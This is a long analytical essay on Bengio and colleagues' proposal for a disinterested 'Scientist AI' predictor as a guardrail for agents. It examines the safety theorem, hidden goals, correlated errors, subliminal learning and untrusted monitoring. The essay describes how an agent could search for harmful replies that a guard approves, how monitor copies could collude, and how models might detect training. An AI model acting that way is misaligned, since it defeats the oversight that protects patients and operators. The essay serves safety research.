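Developers would have less need for several diverse guards if they could train a single predictor that had no reason to help an agent. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues argue that they can. Their argument starts from the training target, the honest posterior P_n, which is fixed once developers have chosen a prior and a dataset. The training objective, J, measures how far the predictor's answers are from P_n. It is zero if they match on every question and positive otherwise, so a predictor cannot improve its score by changing the world.

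The argument also relies on consequence-invariant training. This bans rewarding effects, whether predicted or observed, in the objective, the rule for updating the network and the choice of which saved version to release. The ban even covers some choices that look harmless, such as a vendor deploying several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts come true most often. A version could do well by making its own forecasts come true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup, predicts that Brazil will lose, and then throws the game.

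With unlimited training, the predictor would match P_n, and the guarded system would be as safe as the honest posterior could make it. Every predictor built in practice will fall short of this. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few of these imperfect predictors make errors that jointly support a harmful plan, and that nothing in training favours those few.

### Relabelling equally likely futures

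A developer can easily delete code that rewards certain outcomes, but a preference might enter training less visibly. Bengio and colleagues therefore also define consequence-invariance mathematically.

Imagine a list of every way the world could go, with a prior probability for each. A shuffle, written σ, swaps entries on this list. It has to leave the past as it was, and it may not change the prior probability of any event. For example, a shuffle could swap heads and tails for a fair coin that the hospital will toss tomorrow, along with everything that depends on the toss. A predictor is consequence-invariant if no shuffle changes its answers:

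Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, and σy and σx are their counterparts after the swap. If the coin decides whether ward A or ward B gets new monitors, an invariant predictor must give both wards the same probability of getting them.

The honest posterior always passes this test. The shuffle changes neither the prior nor the past, which includes the dataset, so Bayes' rule gives the same result before and after it. Passing does not show that a predictor is accurate, since one that answers 50 percent to every question also passes.

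A trained predictor will usually fail the test because its errors are uneven. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the requirement to the training process. The objective must give a predictor Q and its relabelled twin σQ the same score, and training must be as likely to turn Q into Q′ as to turn σQ into σQ′. An objective that gave extra credit to predictors whose answers sent the monitors to ward A would break this rule, because the swap would move the credit to different predictors.

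Even-handed training can still produce a predictor that leans toward one ward. If the starting networks are as likely to lean toward ward A as toward ward B, training preserves that balance across many runs, but not necessarily in any single run. Even-handed training protects better when many outcomes are interchangeable. If a harmful outcome is one of 1,000 that the shuffles can swap, and a predictor can steer toward only one of them, the chance that training produces a predictor that steers toward the harmful one is at most 1 in 1,000. With only two such outcomes, the chance could be as high as one half.

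### A random walk that follows its forecast

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a number, z, that moves one step left or right at each turn. Before each step, the predictor forecasts the probability of a move to the right. Any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 then becomes the true probability. (The inequality printed in the paper has the opposite effect, but the rest of the example works only this way.) Every forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a predictor could influence the number's moves while staying accurate, and rewarding accuracy would not prevent this.

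The relevant shuffle is a mirror that swaps left and right, in both the random steps and the deployed forecasts. Consequence-invariance then requires

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z)

If b(z) = Q(right | z) − 1/2 is the predictor's push to the right at position z, this becomes b(−z) = −b(z), so the push at −3 must be the opposite of the push at +3, and the push at 0 must be zero.

Suppose a predictor wants to bring the number to +5. It would forecast 3/4 at every position below 5 and 1/4 at every position above. This gives a push of +1/4 at both −3 and +3, which the condition forbids. Other kinds of steering are compatible with it:

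| Behaviour | Push at −3 | Push at +3 | Compatible with the mirror condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer toward +5 | +1/4 | +1/4 | No |
| Hold the number near 0 | +1/4 | −1/4 | Yes |
| Drive the number away from 0 | −1/4 | +1/4 | Yes |

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a predictor can steer toward 0 and still satisfy the condition, because the mirror leaves 0 unchanged. The condition also permits a predictor to push the number away from 0, which matters because many quantities are harmful when they are too high or too low. If z were the difference between a patient's blood sugar and its target, both extremes would be dangerous, and swapping them would not change the danger. A predictor that pushed the patient toward whichever extreme was closer would satisfy the condition.

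If the walk is instead on a circle and starts at a random point, all positions are interchangeable, so an invariant predictor can't favour any of them. Few real harms have this symmetry. A shuffle must preserve all the probabilities, so it can't swap a patient's death with the patient's survival unless the two were equally likely. The random-walk result also depends on a prior that treats all possible forecasts as equally likely.

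Bengio and colleagues say that the strength of the protection depends on how many distinct alternatives the shuffles can produce, and they leave that analysis open. For a harm with few alternatives, the argument must rely mostly on the plainer rule that developers must not reward outcomes. The paper also leaves open how this rule relates to the formal definition.

### Loss bands and the safety theorem

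Under the safety theorem, a predictor is dangerous if running the guarded system would raise the log-odds of the harmful event H, calculated with the honest posterior, by more than the limit A_safe. This definition does not mention goals, so it applies whether the cause is a hidden goal, a misunderstanding or bad luck.

Training starts from a random network, which predicts very badly. The share of dangerous predictors among all random networks would therefore be weak evidence about trained ones. Bengio and colleagues instead divide predictors into narrow bands of loss J and compare those within the same band. Two predictors in the same band are about equally far from P_n overall, but their errors may fall on different questions.

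The theorem uses two quantities. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, counting only the random networks that happen to fall into that band. C_bad is a cap on how many times larger training can make that share, in any band and at any point in training. An invented example with three bands shows how they work together:

| Loss band | Dangerous before training | Increase from training | Dangerous after training | Share of trained predictors in this band |
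|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 per million | × 2 | 4 per million | 5% |
| Middle | 10 per million | × 3 | 30 per million | 25% |
| Low | 4 per million | × 20 | 80 per million | 70% |

R_shell is 10 per million and C_bad is 20, so by the theorem the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most 200 per million. The actual chance is the average of the fourth column weighted by the fifth, or about 64 per million. The limit is higher because it multiplies the worst share by the worst increase, which come from different bands.

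The proof follows the same calculation. With B for a band, and all probabilities taken at the same step of training,

P(dangerous) = Σ P(dangerous | B) × P(B)

≤ Σ C_bad × R_shell × P(B)

= C_bad × R_shell

The first line splits the predictors by band. In the second line, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most C_bad times its share before training, which is at most R_shell. The last line follows because the probabilities of the bands add up to 1. This is Theorem 5.26 of the paper.

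The proof is short because it assumes almost everything that would be hard to show. Its main premise is that some finite C_bad exists, however large. If one predictor in a million was dangerous before training and every one was dangerous afterwards, C_bad would be a million and the theorem would still hold, with a limit of 1. Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once a reader grants this premise. They add that nobody can directly compute either factor in practice, and that they have not yet established a small R_shell for any specific scenario.

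When LawZero (2026) released the paper, it fairly described it as a formal case that rests on assumptions. *The Case for Scientist AI* claims more than the proof shows when it states that this kind of training "does not produce a schemer".

### Reasons to expect dangerous predictors to be rare

The case for a small R_shell is that a large harm needs many errors in the right places. Bengio and colleagues return to the mental-health chatbot that a predictor guards, and suppose that harming 100 users would take 100 wrongly approved replies for each of them. If 1 percent of the predictors in a band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is

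0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

They offer this figure as an illustration and point out that the theorem does not assume independence. The figure is weak evidence because nearly all of its smallness comes from assuming independence. Suppose that one predictor in 1,000 takes "severe harm" to mean "harm that a doctor recorded". It could misjudge most of the 10,000 replies for this one reason, and R_shell would then be closer to 1 in 1,000. Neural networks are prone to shared causes of this kind because the same weights produce all their answers.

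An appendix to the paper gives a more careful argument from geometry. It treats a predictor's errors as a direction in a space with d dimensions, roughly one for each possible question, of which m matter to the harmful plan. If every direction is equally likely, an average share s = m/d of the total squared error falls on the questions that matter. The chance that this share reaches some higher level v is at most

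exp(−(d/2) × [v ln(v/s) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/(1 − s))])

Suppose that 10,000 of a million questions matter, so s is 1 percent, and that the plan succeeds if the share reaches 2 percent. The formula gives about 10^−850. Now suppose that the answers share weights, so the errors can vary in only 1,000 independent directions, of which 10 matter. s and v are unchanged, but the formula gives 14 percent. The rarity of dangerous predictors therefore depends on how many independent ways a network can be wrong, which may be far fewer than the questions it can answer. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors can stop being rare if harmful errors lie in directions that hardly affect the loss.

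They argue that C_bad should be small because training has no information about which predictors are dangerous. It uses only such things as the remaining errors and the gradients, which indicate how to change the weights to reduce the loss. It could concentrate on dangerous predictors only if danger happened to correlate with something it uses. The argument is plausible when the danger consists of many unrelated errors, but less plausible when a useful ability contributes to the danger. For example, a network that is good at working out long plans may forecast people's behaviour better, and training would favour it for that reason.

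The paper suggests ways to test both factors, C_bad and R_shell. To test C_bad, researchers could check whether the gradients of predictors with the same loss reveal which ones fail a stand-in test for danger. If so, C_bad may be large. To test R_shell, they could train many predictors from different random starts and look for dangerous ones among those whose losses fall within a narrow band.

Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would be much weaker evidence for it. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 trained predictors are dangerous, researchers would need about 30,000 separate training runs without a dangerous result. That is possible for small networks but not for the large one a hospital would use. Researchers would also need a way to recognise a dangerous predictor, but the definition of "dangerous"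 depends on P_n, which nobody can compute.

### Whether a goal could arise by accident

A trained network might contain an inner optimizer, a part that searches for answers that serve some goal, even if nobody intended it to. Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem already covers this case, because a predictor whose hidden goal leads to harm is one kind of dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would also have to either give many wrong answers, which would raise its loss, or reveal the goal in the Explainer's statements.

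But the rise in loss can be very small. Suppose that 1 percent of the training questions concern harm, and that a hidden policy affects one in 10,000 of those. On the affected questions the predictor answers 0.2 percent when the honest answer is 4.1 percent, and on all others it is as accurate as an ordinary predictor. Under the logarithmic score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, each false answer adds about 0.086 to the loss. Averaged over all the questions, the policy adds less than a ten-millionth. If ordinary approximation errors add 0.001 on average, their effect is over 10,000 times as large. A predictor with the hidden goal would therefore have almost the same loss as one without it.

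The argument from counting errors is also weaker if the predictor has a goal. Ten thousand separate mistakes are unlikely to line up by chance, but a single goal could produce all of them. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how often training produces such a goal.

There is good reason to expect that training seldom gives a predictor a goal by accident. Training rewards an agent's goal whenever it helps the agent succeed, but it never rewards a goal in a predictor, where the goal takes up capacity that could have improved the forecasts and makes some answers slightly worse. The predictor's lack of memory would also make a long plan hard to carry out. An accidental goal is therefore much less likely in a predictor than in an agent, but how much less likely is unknown, and the paper reports no experiments that would help to estimate it.

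Keeping training apart from the world may not be enough to prevent goal-like behaviour. A model that forecasts what people will do over months has to learn how people pursue goals, including by deceiving others, and it might apply that knowledge to its own answers. Whether a model is predicting or acting can also depend on how its predictions are used. A model that rates chess moves becomes a chess player if someone always plays the move it rates highest. In the hospital, the guardrail acts on every verdict, so the predictor's answers already affect the world directly.

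The best reply is that agency comes in degrees, and some kinds of training push toward it much harder than others. At one extreme would be a system that makes decisions every second for years and is rewarded according to a company's share price. Training would keep whatever behaviour best steered the world toward that reward. Language models that developers reward for finishing tasks are some way below this extreme. A predictor whose answers are each scored against fixed data is near the bottom. It may accurately model how people deceive each other, but nothing in its training made deception useful to it.

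This reply supports the claim that goals are much less likely to arise, but it doesn't rule them out. It also compares systems that took equal effort to train. If a goal-free predictor needs far more computation to become capable enough to guard an agent, the extra training could give accidental goals more opportunity to develop, which would reduce its advantage.

### Whether any current system meets the requirements

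Today's commercial language models do not meet the requirements. Developers train them on ordinary text without contextualization, then reward them for answers that people approve of. A base model, which has not gone through the second stage, comes closer because it learns from a fixed collection of text and nobody has rewarded it for its effects. But it learns to predict the next word a person would write rather than to estimate whether a statement is true.

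LawZero does not seem to have a complete system yet either. The 2026 paper lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no finished method for achieving it. *LawZero*, a page by the research training programme MATS, lists contextualization and uncertainty estimation as topics for new projects. In late July, LawZero (2026) announced that it will train and evaluate core components at scale using computing resources donated by the chipmaker NVIDIA.

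If LawZero follows its short-term plan of adapting an existing language model, its first products could fall outside the theorem, because Bengio and colleagues specify in the 2026 paper that the predictor does not start from such a model. They say experiments with an adapted model could still provide evidence about the approach.

The starting point matters because R_shell describes the predictors that exist before the new training begins. A random network has essentially no goals, but an existing language model may have acquired some. If it has, a large share of the predictors that resemble it could already be dangerous, and the product of C_bad and R_shell would give no useful limit, even if every later training step was consequence-invariant.

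The hospital would need the vendor's training records to find out whether the vendor met the requirements, because it cannot establish this by questioning the predictor. Bengio and colleagues say that consequence-invariant training is difficult to certify from behaviour alone. The records should show which model the vendor started from, where every training score came from, and how the vendor chose the version it released. If the vendor picked that version after a trial in which doctors rated how useful the verdicts were, the predictor does not qualify, however good its answers are.

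### Who supplies the coordination

Suppose a vendor meets every requirement and the predictor has no goal of any kind. A harmful plan still needs many errors to line up, but an agent that searches for approved actions can line them up itself.

The chatbot example shows how much difference this makes. The calculation that gave 10^−20,000 fixes the reply at each of the 10,000 turns in advance and asks how many predictors would approve all of them. But the chatbot writes the replies, and it can revise each one until it passes, as the agent did in the earlier 50-step plan. With the same 1 percent error rate and the same assumption of independence, the results are:

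| Harmful versions the chatbot can try per turn | Share of predictors that let the whole plan through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^−20,000 |
| 3 | about 10^−15,000 |
| 100 | about 10^−1,979 |
| 500 | about 2 × 10^−29 |
| 1,000 | 65% |
| 2,000 | more than 99.99% |

The predictors are the same in every row, with the same scattered errors. None of them favours the plan. All the coordination comes from the chatbot's choice of replies.

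The theorem remains true, but it is no longer reassuring. It defines a dangerous predictor by what happens when the guarded system runs, including what the agent does. With an agent that can try 2,000 versions per turn, almost every predictor with this error rate would count as dangerous, so R_shell would be close to 1. C_bad is at least 1 because it has to hold from the start of training, when nothing has changed yet. Their product would therefore be about 1 or more, a limit that any probability satisfies.

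The geometric argument in the appendix has the same problem. It allows for more than one pattern of errors that would serve the plan, and its limit rises in proportion to their number. A chatbot with 2,000 versions of each of 10,000 turns can choose among about 10^33,000 conversations. Even if each conversation had only a 10^−20,000 chance of passing all the way through, a great many would be expected to pass.

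The table is as artificial as the original figure, since real errors cluster and such a long search would be easy to notice, but it gives another reason to limit the agent's attempts. With three attempts per turn, the plan is almost as unlikely to succeed as it was with one, as long as the agent cannot predict the verdicts. In this example, the limit on attempts protects the hospital at least as much as the predictor's lack of a motive does.

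None of this contradicts the paper. Bengio and colleagues exclude adversarial queries and agentic scaffolds built on the predictor from their guarantee, and they leave for future work whether it holds when several predictors interact. But guarding agents is the first use LawZero has planned. In LawZero's announcement of the paper, Iulian Serban, who directs research and development there, called Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". The theorem does not support that claim for an agent that searches, although a predictor without a motive would still be a better guard than an equally accurate one with a motive.

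Researchers could test for a motive separately from the effects of search. They could let the same agent search against the trained predictor and against a comparison model that makes the same number and size of errors, but in random places. If the agent gets about as much harm past both, search is enough to explain the result. If it gets much more past the trained predictor, that predictor's errors fit the agent's plan better than chance would explain. The cause might be a hidden goal, or a blind spot that the agent and the predictor share because they learned from the same text.

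## Choosing what the predictor is built from: the shared base model

A shared blind spot is more likely if developers build the agent and the predictor from the same base model. Suppose the hospital's agent runs on a model from company A. The guardrail vendor could start from A's base model, adapt one from company B, or train a new one from scratch.

Using A's base model is the cheapest way to give the predictor the same general capability as the agent. When A releases a better model, the vendor can upgrade both systems together. Adapting B's model costs about as much, but that model may be weaker than the agent, and the gap may widen with each of A's releases. Training from scratch costs far more, but it lets the developers decide what the predictor learns from, and the predictor inherits no goals from an existing model. At LawZero's launch, Bengio said the first aim was to demonstrate the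 method so that donors, governments or AI companies would pay for training at the scale of the leading models, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

How much independence is worth paying for depends on how often the agent and the predictor would overlook the same harm.

### How often both systems miss the same harm

Suppose the agent drops any plan that it recognises as harmful. A harmful plan then goes ahead only if the agent and the predictor both overlook the harm. If each overlooks 5 percent of harms, independently of the other, both overlook 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent. Correlated errors raise this figure:

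P(both miss) = p_A × p_Q + ρ × √(p_A(1 − p_A) × p_Q(1 − p_Q))

Here p_A and p_Q are the shares of harms that the agent and the predictor overlook. ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With 5 percent for both systems, the formula becomes 0.0025 + 0.0475ρ:

| Correlation | Harms that both overlook | Predictor's miss rate on harms the agent overlooked |
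|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 0.9 | 4.5% | 90.5% |

The last column shows what the hospital will experience, because this agent submits only plans in which it saw no harm. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because the predictor catches 95 percent of harmful requests overall in every row. With a correlation of 0.5, however, it catches fewer than half of the harmful requests that reach it.

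An agent that is willing to submit plans it knows to be harmful no longer filters them out. If it picks harmful plans without regard to how they look, the predictor misses 5 percent of them whatever the correlation. But the agent can also use its own judgement to guess the predictor's verdicts, which works only because the two systems make similar errors. If it submits only harmful plans that it would have rated as safe itself, the last column applies again, and more than half of its plans pass when the correlation is 0.5.

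### Why separately written programs fail together

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. They hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the programs' outputs by vote. This works best if the teams make unrelated mistakes, and in 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether they do. Students at two American universities, working independently from the same specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

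Six of the versions never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as if they had failed independently at the same rates. On two inputs, eight versions failed. Writing the versions separately still helped, since a randomly chosen pair failed together roughly fifty times less often than a single version failed.

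Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation the year before. Some inputs are harder than others, and what is hard for one programmer tends to be hard for the next. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. Two programs written separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², and averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the rate at which the two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice two programs fail together more often than that, even if their authors had no contact.

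Suppose that one in ten harmful requests at the hospital is hard to catch, that a newly trained predictor has a 50 percent chance of missing each hard one, and that every predictor catches the rest. Each predictor then misses 5 percent of harmful requests. Two predictors both miss 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 percent, ten times the 0.25 percent expected if their misses were independent, even though their developers exchanged nothing. The correlation between their misses is about 0.47.

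In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that use different methods, so that the difficulty of an input depends on the method:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance can be zero, or even negative if the inputs hard for one method are easy for the other. This suggests the hospital should look for a predictor for which the hard requests are different from those that are hard for the agent. A different company name on the model is only an indirect sign of that.

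A new method could help more with some of the earlier examples than with others. No text mentions that the infusion pumps return to the old dose, so A's model, B's model, and a model trained from scratch on the same records would all have difficulty judging the restart. A new method is more likely to help with the 60 deleted drug warnings, because a predictor that lists relevant statements and checks each one might find the exception that an ordinary language model overlooks. Contextualization might also help with claims that many people repeat and few check. These are reasons to expect a new kind of training to reduce the correlation, but nobody has measured whether it does.

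### Similar mistakes in models from different companies

Existing language models share far more errors than chance would explain. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and those of 349 models to another 12,032. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time in the group of 71 and 42 percent in the group of 349. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33 and 13 percent of the time.

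Using models from different developers removed only a small part of this agreement. In the larger group, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and sharing a base architecture with another 7.6 points. In the smaller group, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, less than half the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy. One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A hospital that buys its agent and its guard from different companies could therefore get two nearly identical models.

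Using many models helped less than one might expect. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had each firm rank applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interview the top quarter. With 20 firms, around 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the roughly 0.3 percent expected if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of these applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so shared errors need not explain the whole difference.

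These agreement rates cannot take the place of ρ in the formula. They measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer once both are wrong, whereas a guardrail has only one way to miss a harm. A measure that comes closer is in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025). It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

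κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models give to each answer, but the simple version is enough for verdicts that either catch a harm or miss it. Suppose the hospital asks both the predictor and the agent to judge 1,000 requests that it knows are harmful. Both miss 26, each misses another 24 that the other catches, and both catch the remaining 926, so they agree on 95.2 percent. Two independent systems that each miss 5 percent would agree on 90.5 percent, so κ is 0.047/0.095, or about 0.5. Because the two miss rates are equal here, κ is the same as the correlation ρ, and the hospital can estimate ρ from an ordinary list of test cases. The estimate assumes that the agent answers honestly.

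Goel and colleagues used their measure to compare 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy. The trend was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that changing the architecture might not be enough to reverse it.

This is awkward for Bengio's proposal, because a guard capable enough to keep up with the agent may also share its mistakes. The evidence is limited, though, because the questions tested knowledge and reasoning in multiple-choice form, and none of the models had been trained to estimate harm. Two highly capable systems may also make so few errors that they rarely miss the same harm, even if their errors overlap heavily. If each missed 1 percent of harms and their misses had a correlation of 0.9, both systems would miss the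 same 0.9 percent of harms, which is better than the 2.6 percent in the earlier table.

### Models that favour outputs like their own

Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported in 2024 that language models tend to rate their own summaries more highly than human readers do. Models that were better at recognising their own text favoured it more. A predictor might therefore give a lower estimate of harm when the request contains an explanation by an agent that writes like the predictor's base model.

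Goel and colleagues tested whether choosing a different model as the judge avoids this bias. Nine judges graded 39 models' written answers to difficult questions without access to the correct answers. Each judge tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes were more similar to its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71 percent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67 percent for one of Meta's Llama models, although the small Qwen model had scored lower on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41 percent against 51 percent).

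Such a result requires neither loyalty nor recognition. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the judge's own company, because a judge that believes a wrong answer will mark it as correct. Similarly, a predictor that believes reminders reach everyone will approve a plan that relies on them, whoever wrote it. Goel and colleagues caution that their results do not show that similarity causes the higher marks.

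The hospital can reduce a bias toward familiar writing by having the scaffold put every request into a standard form, with one field for the proposed change and another for the agent's reasons, labelled as claims. The standard form does not correct a false belief that the two systems share.

### Subliminal learning

A common base model might also make it easier for a trait to pass from the agent to the predictor. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, which they called subliminal learning. For example, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then trained a "student" from the same base model on the lists. After this training, the student named owls as its favourite animal more often.

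The mathematics behind this is short if the changes are small. Let Δ_T be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and suppose the student starts from the same weights as the teacher did. If the student takes one small step toward matching the teacher's outputs, its own weights change by approximately

Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T

where η is the step size and J describes how much each output changes with each weight. It follows that

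Δ_T · Δ_S = η |J Δ_T|² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's, whatever the outputs are about. This argument requires the two models to start from the same weights, because otherwise the same change could have different effects in each.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the effect can still occur without a common starting point. They trained small language models on numbers generated by teacher models with a favourite animal. In the Pythia family, 97 percent of the students built from the teacher's own base model named the animal with a higher probability than any student in the control group did. Among these students, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points. When the student's base model had different starting weights and had read its training text in a different order, only 19 percent of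 students did so, and their median increase was 0.8 points. The gap was smaller in the OLMo family, where the median increase was 9.6 points for students that shared the teacher's base model and 2.5 points for students whose base model differed in both starting weights and training text.

The effect of a shared base model also depended on the training method. When the student wrote its own text and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, teachers that shared the student's base model did not consistently pass on more of their preference. In 13 of 30 pairs of different models, the teacher passed on more than a teacher from the student's own base did. So building the predictor from B's model gives some protection against subliminal learning, but not reliable protection.

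Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depended heavily on the settings of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the weights, although Tang and colleagues found it when they trained all the weights of a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on context. One student named wolves in 97.9 percent of its answers when its prompt opened with the same instructions as in training, but in only 13 percent when the instructions were missing. This dependence on context is only partly reassuring for a guardrail, because the scaffold would put nearly the same instructions at the top of every question.

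Subliminal learning requires training on another model's outputs, so sharing a base model isn't enough to cause it. The hospital's vendor would also have to train the predictor on the agent's requests, reasoning or logs. Reading the data before training would give little protection. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) places the effect in a wider class in which human readers and language models checking the training data find little or no trace of the bias.

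Most of the experiments transferred simple preferences, such as a fondness for owls, which are very different from a verdict that serves a harmful plan. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extended the experiments to models that process images, and also cites earlier findings that misaligned behaviour can pass between models in this way. None of these studies measured a harm estimate. The students also learned to imitate their teachers' outputs, whereas a Scientist AI would learn from a record that the agent wrote something. It is not known whether that difference blocks the effect. Until someone tests it, a vendor that starts from the agent's base model has good reason to keep the agent's outputs out of the predictor's training data.

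### Using an untrusted model as the guard

Untrusted monitoring means having a possibly misaligned model watch another model. The monitor is often a copy of the model it watches, because developers may have no trustworthy model that is equally capable. Research on AI control has found that copies of a model can coordinate to let harmful work through when researchers instruct them to, and that countermeasures make this harder but do not rule it out.

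A predictor that the vendor adapts from the agent's base model is an untrusted monitor unless there is good evidence that the new training removed any goals it started with. If the base model had a harmful goal, the agent probably has it too, and the two would then share the motive that collusion requires.

A predictor adapted from B's model could also have inherited goals. It would collude only if those goals favoured the plan of an agent from a different company, which is less likely than a match between two systems built from the same base. Such a match is still plausible, because both companies trained on human writing, and a tendency such as protecting whoever faces shutdown could appear in both models. Training the predictor from scratch removes inherited goals altogether, which is a stronger reason to do it than the uncertain prospect of less correlated errors.

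### What LawZero has built so far

Bengio and colleagues propose training the predictor from scratch, except in experiments. They want it to learn only from contextualized data, whereas an existing language model has already learned from ordinary text. Their safety argument also depends on the predictor having enough contextualized data to learn what factual statements mean.

LawZero plans to begin with existing models. In July 2026, its immediate goal was a tool that others could attach to those models as a guardrail, as Patriquin reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (2026). Catherine Saine, who runs its operations, said that LawZero might work with companies such as Cohere, a Toronto AI developer, to build its method into their systems, and that "maybe at the end we'll have a totally new model".

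The experiments that LawZero lists on its research page also use existing models. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models during one sentence of a text, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy, and some could learn to distinguish two kinds of disturbance. One kind resembles a technique that developers use only in training, so a model might be able to notice when it is in training, which is a safety concern. The experiments did not measure how well a Scientist AI estimates harm, and the page lists no results from a trained Scientist AI predictor. The training that LawZero plans with NVIDIA's donated computing resources may produce such results.

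Whether a first product would share a base model with the agent it guards depends on the customer. Be Giant names Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini among the systems LawZero wants to guard. Neither company publishes the weights of those models, so a guard that LawZero adapts from an open model would have a different base, and it would have to match Claude or Gemini in capability. If LawZero instead builds its method into the model of a company that also sells agents, the guard and the agent could well have the same base.

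### Trading accuracy for independence

A hospital that wants a guard soon will therefore probably have to choose between an adapted version of A's model and an adapted version of B's. Suppose the version of A's model misses 5 percent of harms and its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the agent's. The version of B's model is weaker and misses 10 percent, but its correlation with the agent is only 0.1. If the agent itself overlooks 5 percent of harms and drops the plans it recognises as harmful, the results are:

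| Predictor | Harms it misses in an ordinary test | Harms that both it and the agent miss |
|---|---|---|
| From A's base model, correlation 0.5 | 5% | 2.6% |
| From B's model, correlation 0.1 | 10% | 1.2% |
| From B's model, correlation 0.4 | 10% | 3.1% |

If the correlation is 0.1, the weaker predictor, built from B's model, is a better guard than the one built from A's base model, and it would remain better until it missed 32 percent of harms. But if the correlation is 0.4, B's model is worse on both counts. That is a realistic possibility, because changing developers had only a small effect in the data of Kim and colleagues. With these miss rates, B's model is the better choice only if the correlation is below about 0.33.

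If the agent ignores harm and does not try to guess the verdicts, its own judgement offers no protection, and the predictor from A's base model is better because its ordinary miss rate is lower. If the agent submits only harmful plans that it judges safe, the correlation matters again. The predictor from A's base model would miss 52.5 percent of those plans, and the one from B's, with a correlation of 0.1, would miss 23 percent.

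The hospital could also run both predictors and block an action if either gives a high estimate. It would catch at least as many harms as with the better predictor alone, but it would pay for two predictors and block more safe actions. This is probably worth it for changes that could injure patients, but not for moving a single appointment.

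## Checking for simulated agents inside the predictor

A predictor trained from scratch inherits no goals, but it still has to represent the goals of others to predict what they will do. It may therefore contain simulated agents, which are goal-directed characters or systems that it models internally. One of these agents could end up determining the predictor's answers.

### Modelling a goal without having it

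A nurse who knows that a patient is desperate to go home can predict that he will understate his pain. To do so, she has to work out what he wants, what he thinks the doctor will do with his answer, and what he would say to get his way. She can do this without wanting him discharged herself. Understanding his goal helps her protect him, because she knows to examine him instead of relying on what he says.

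The predictor is in a similar position with an agent that manages the hospital's beds and earns rewards for keeping some of them free. In familiar situations, the predictor could forecast the agent's behaviour from past behaviour alone. In a new situation, such as the first day of a flu epidemic, it has to work out which actions would free the most beds, which amounts to doing some of the agent's planning. Bengio and colleagues argue in their 2025 proposal that a modeller does not have to be an agent to model agents scientifically, and the nurse is a good example.

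The risk from simulating the agent depends on how the predictor uses the result. If the predictor works out that the agent would call an action safe, and treats this as a fact about the agent, the agent's goal doesn't control the verdict. If the predictor returns the agent's judgement as its own estimate, the agent in effect approves its own request. This would count as collusion as defined earlier, because the verdicts would follow a policy that serves the agent's plan. It could happen even if training never gave the predictor a goal, deliberately or by accident.

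### One question answered in two ways

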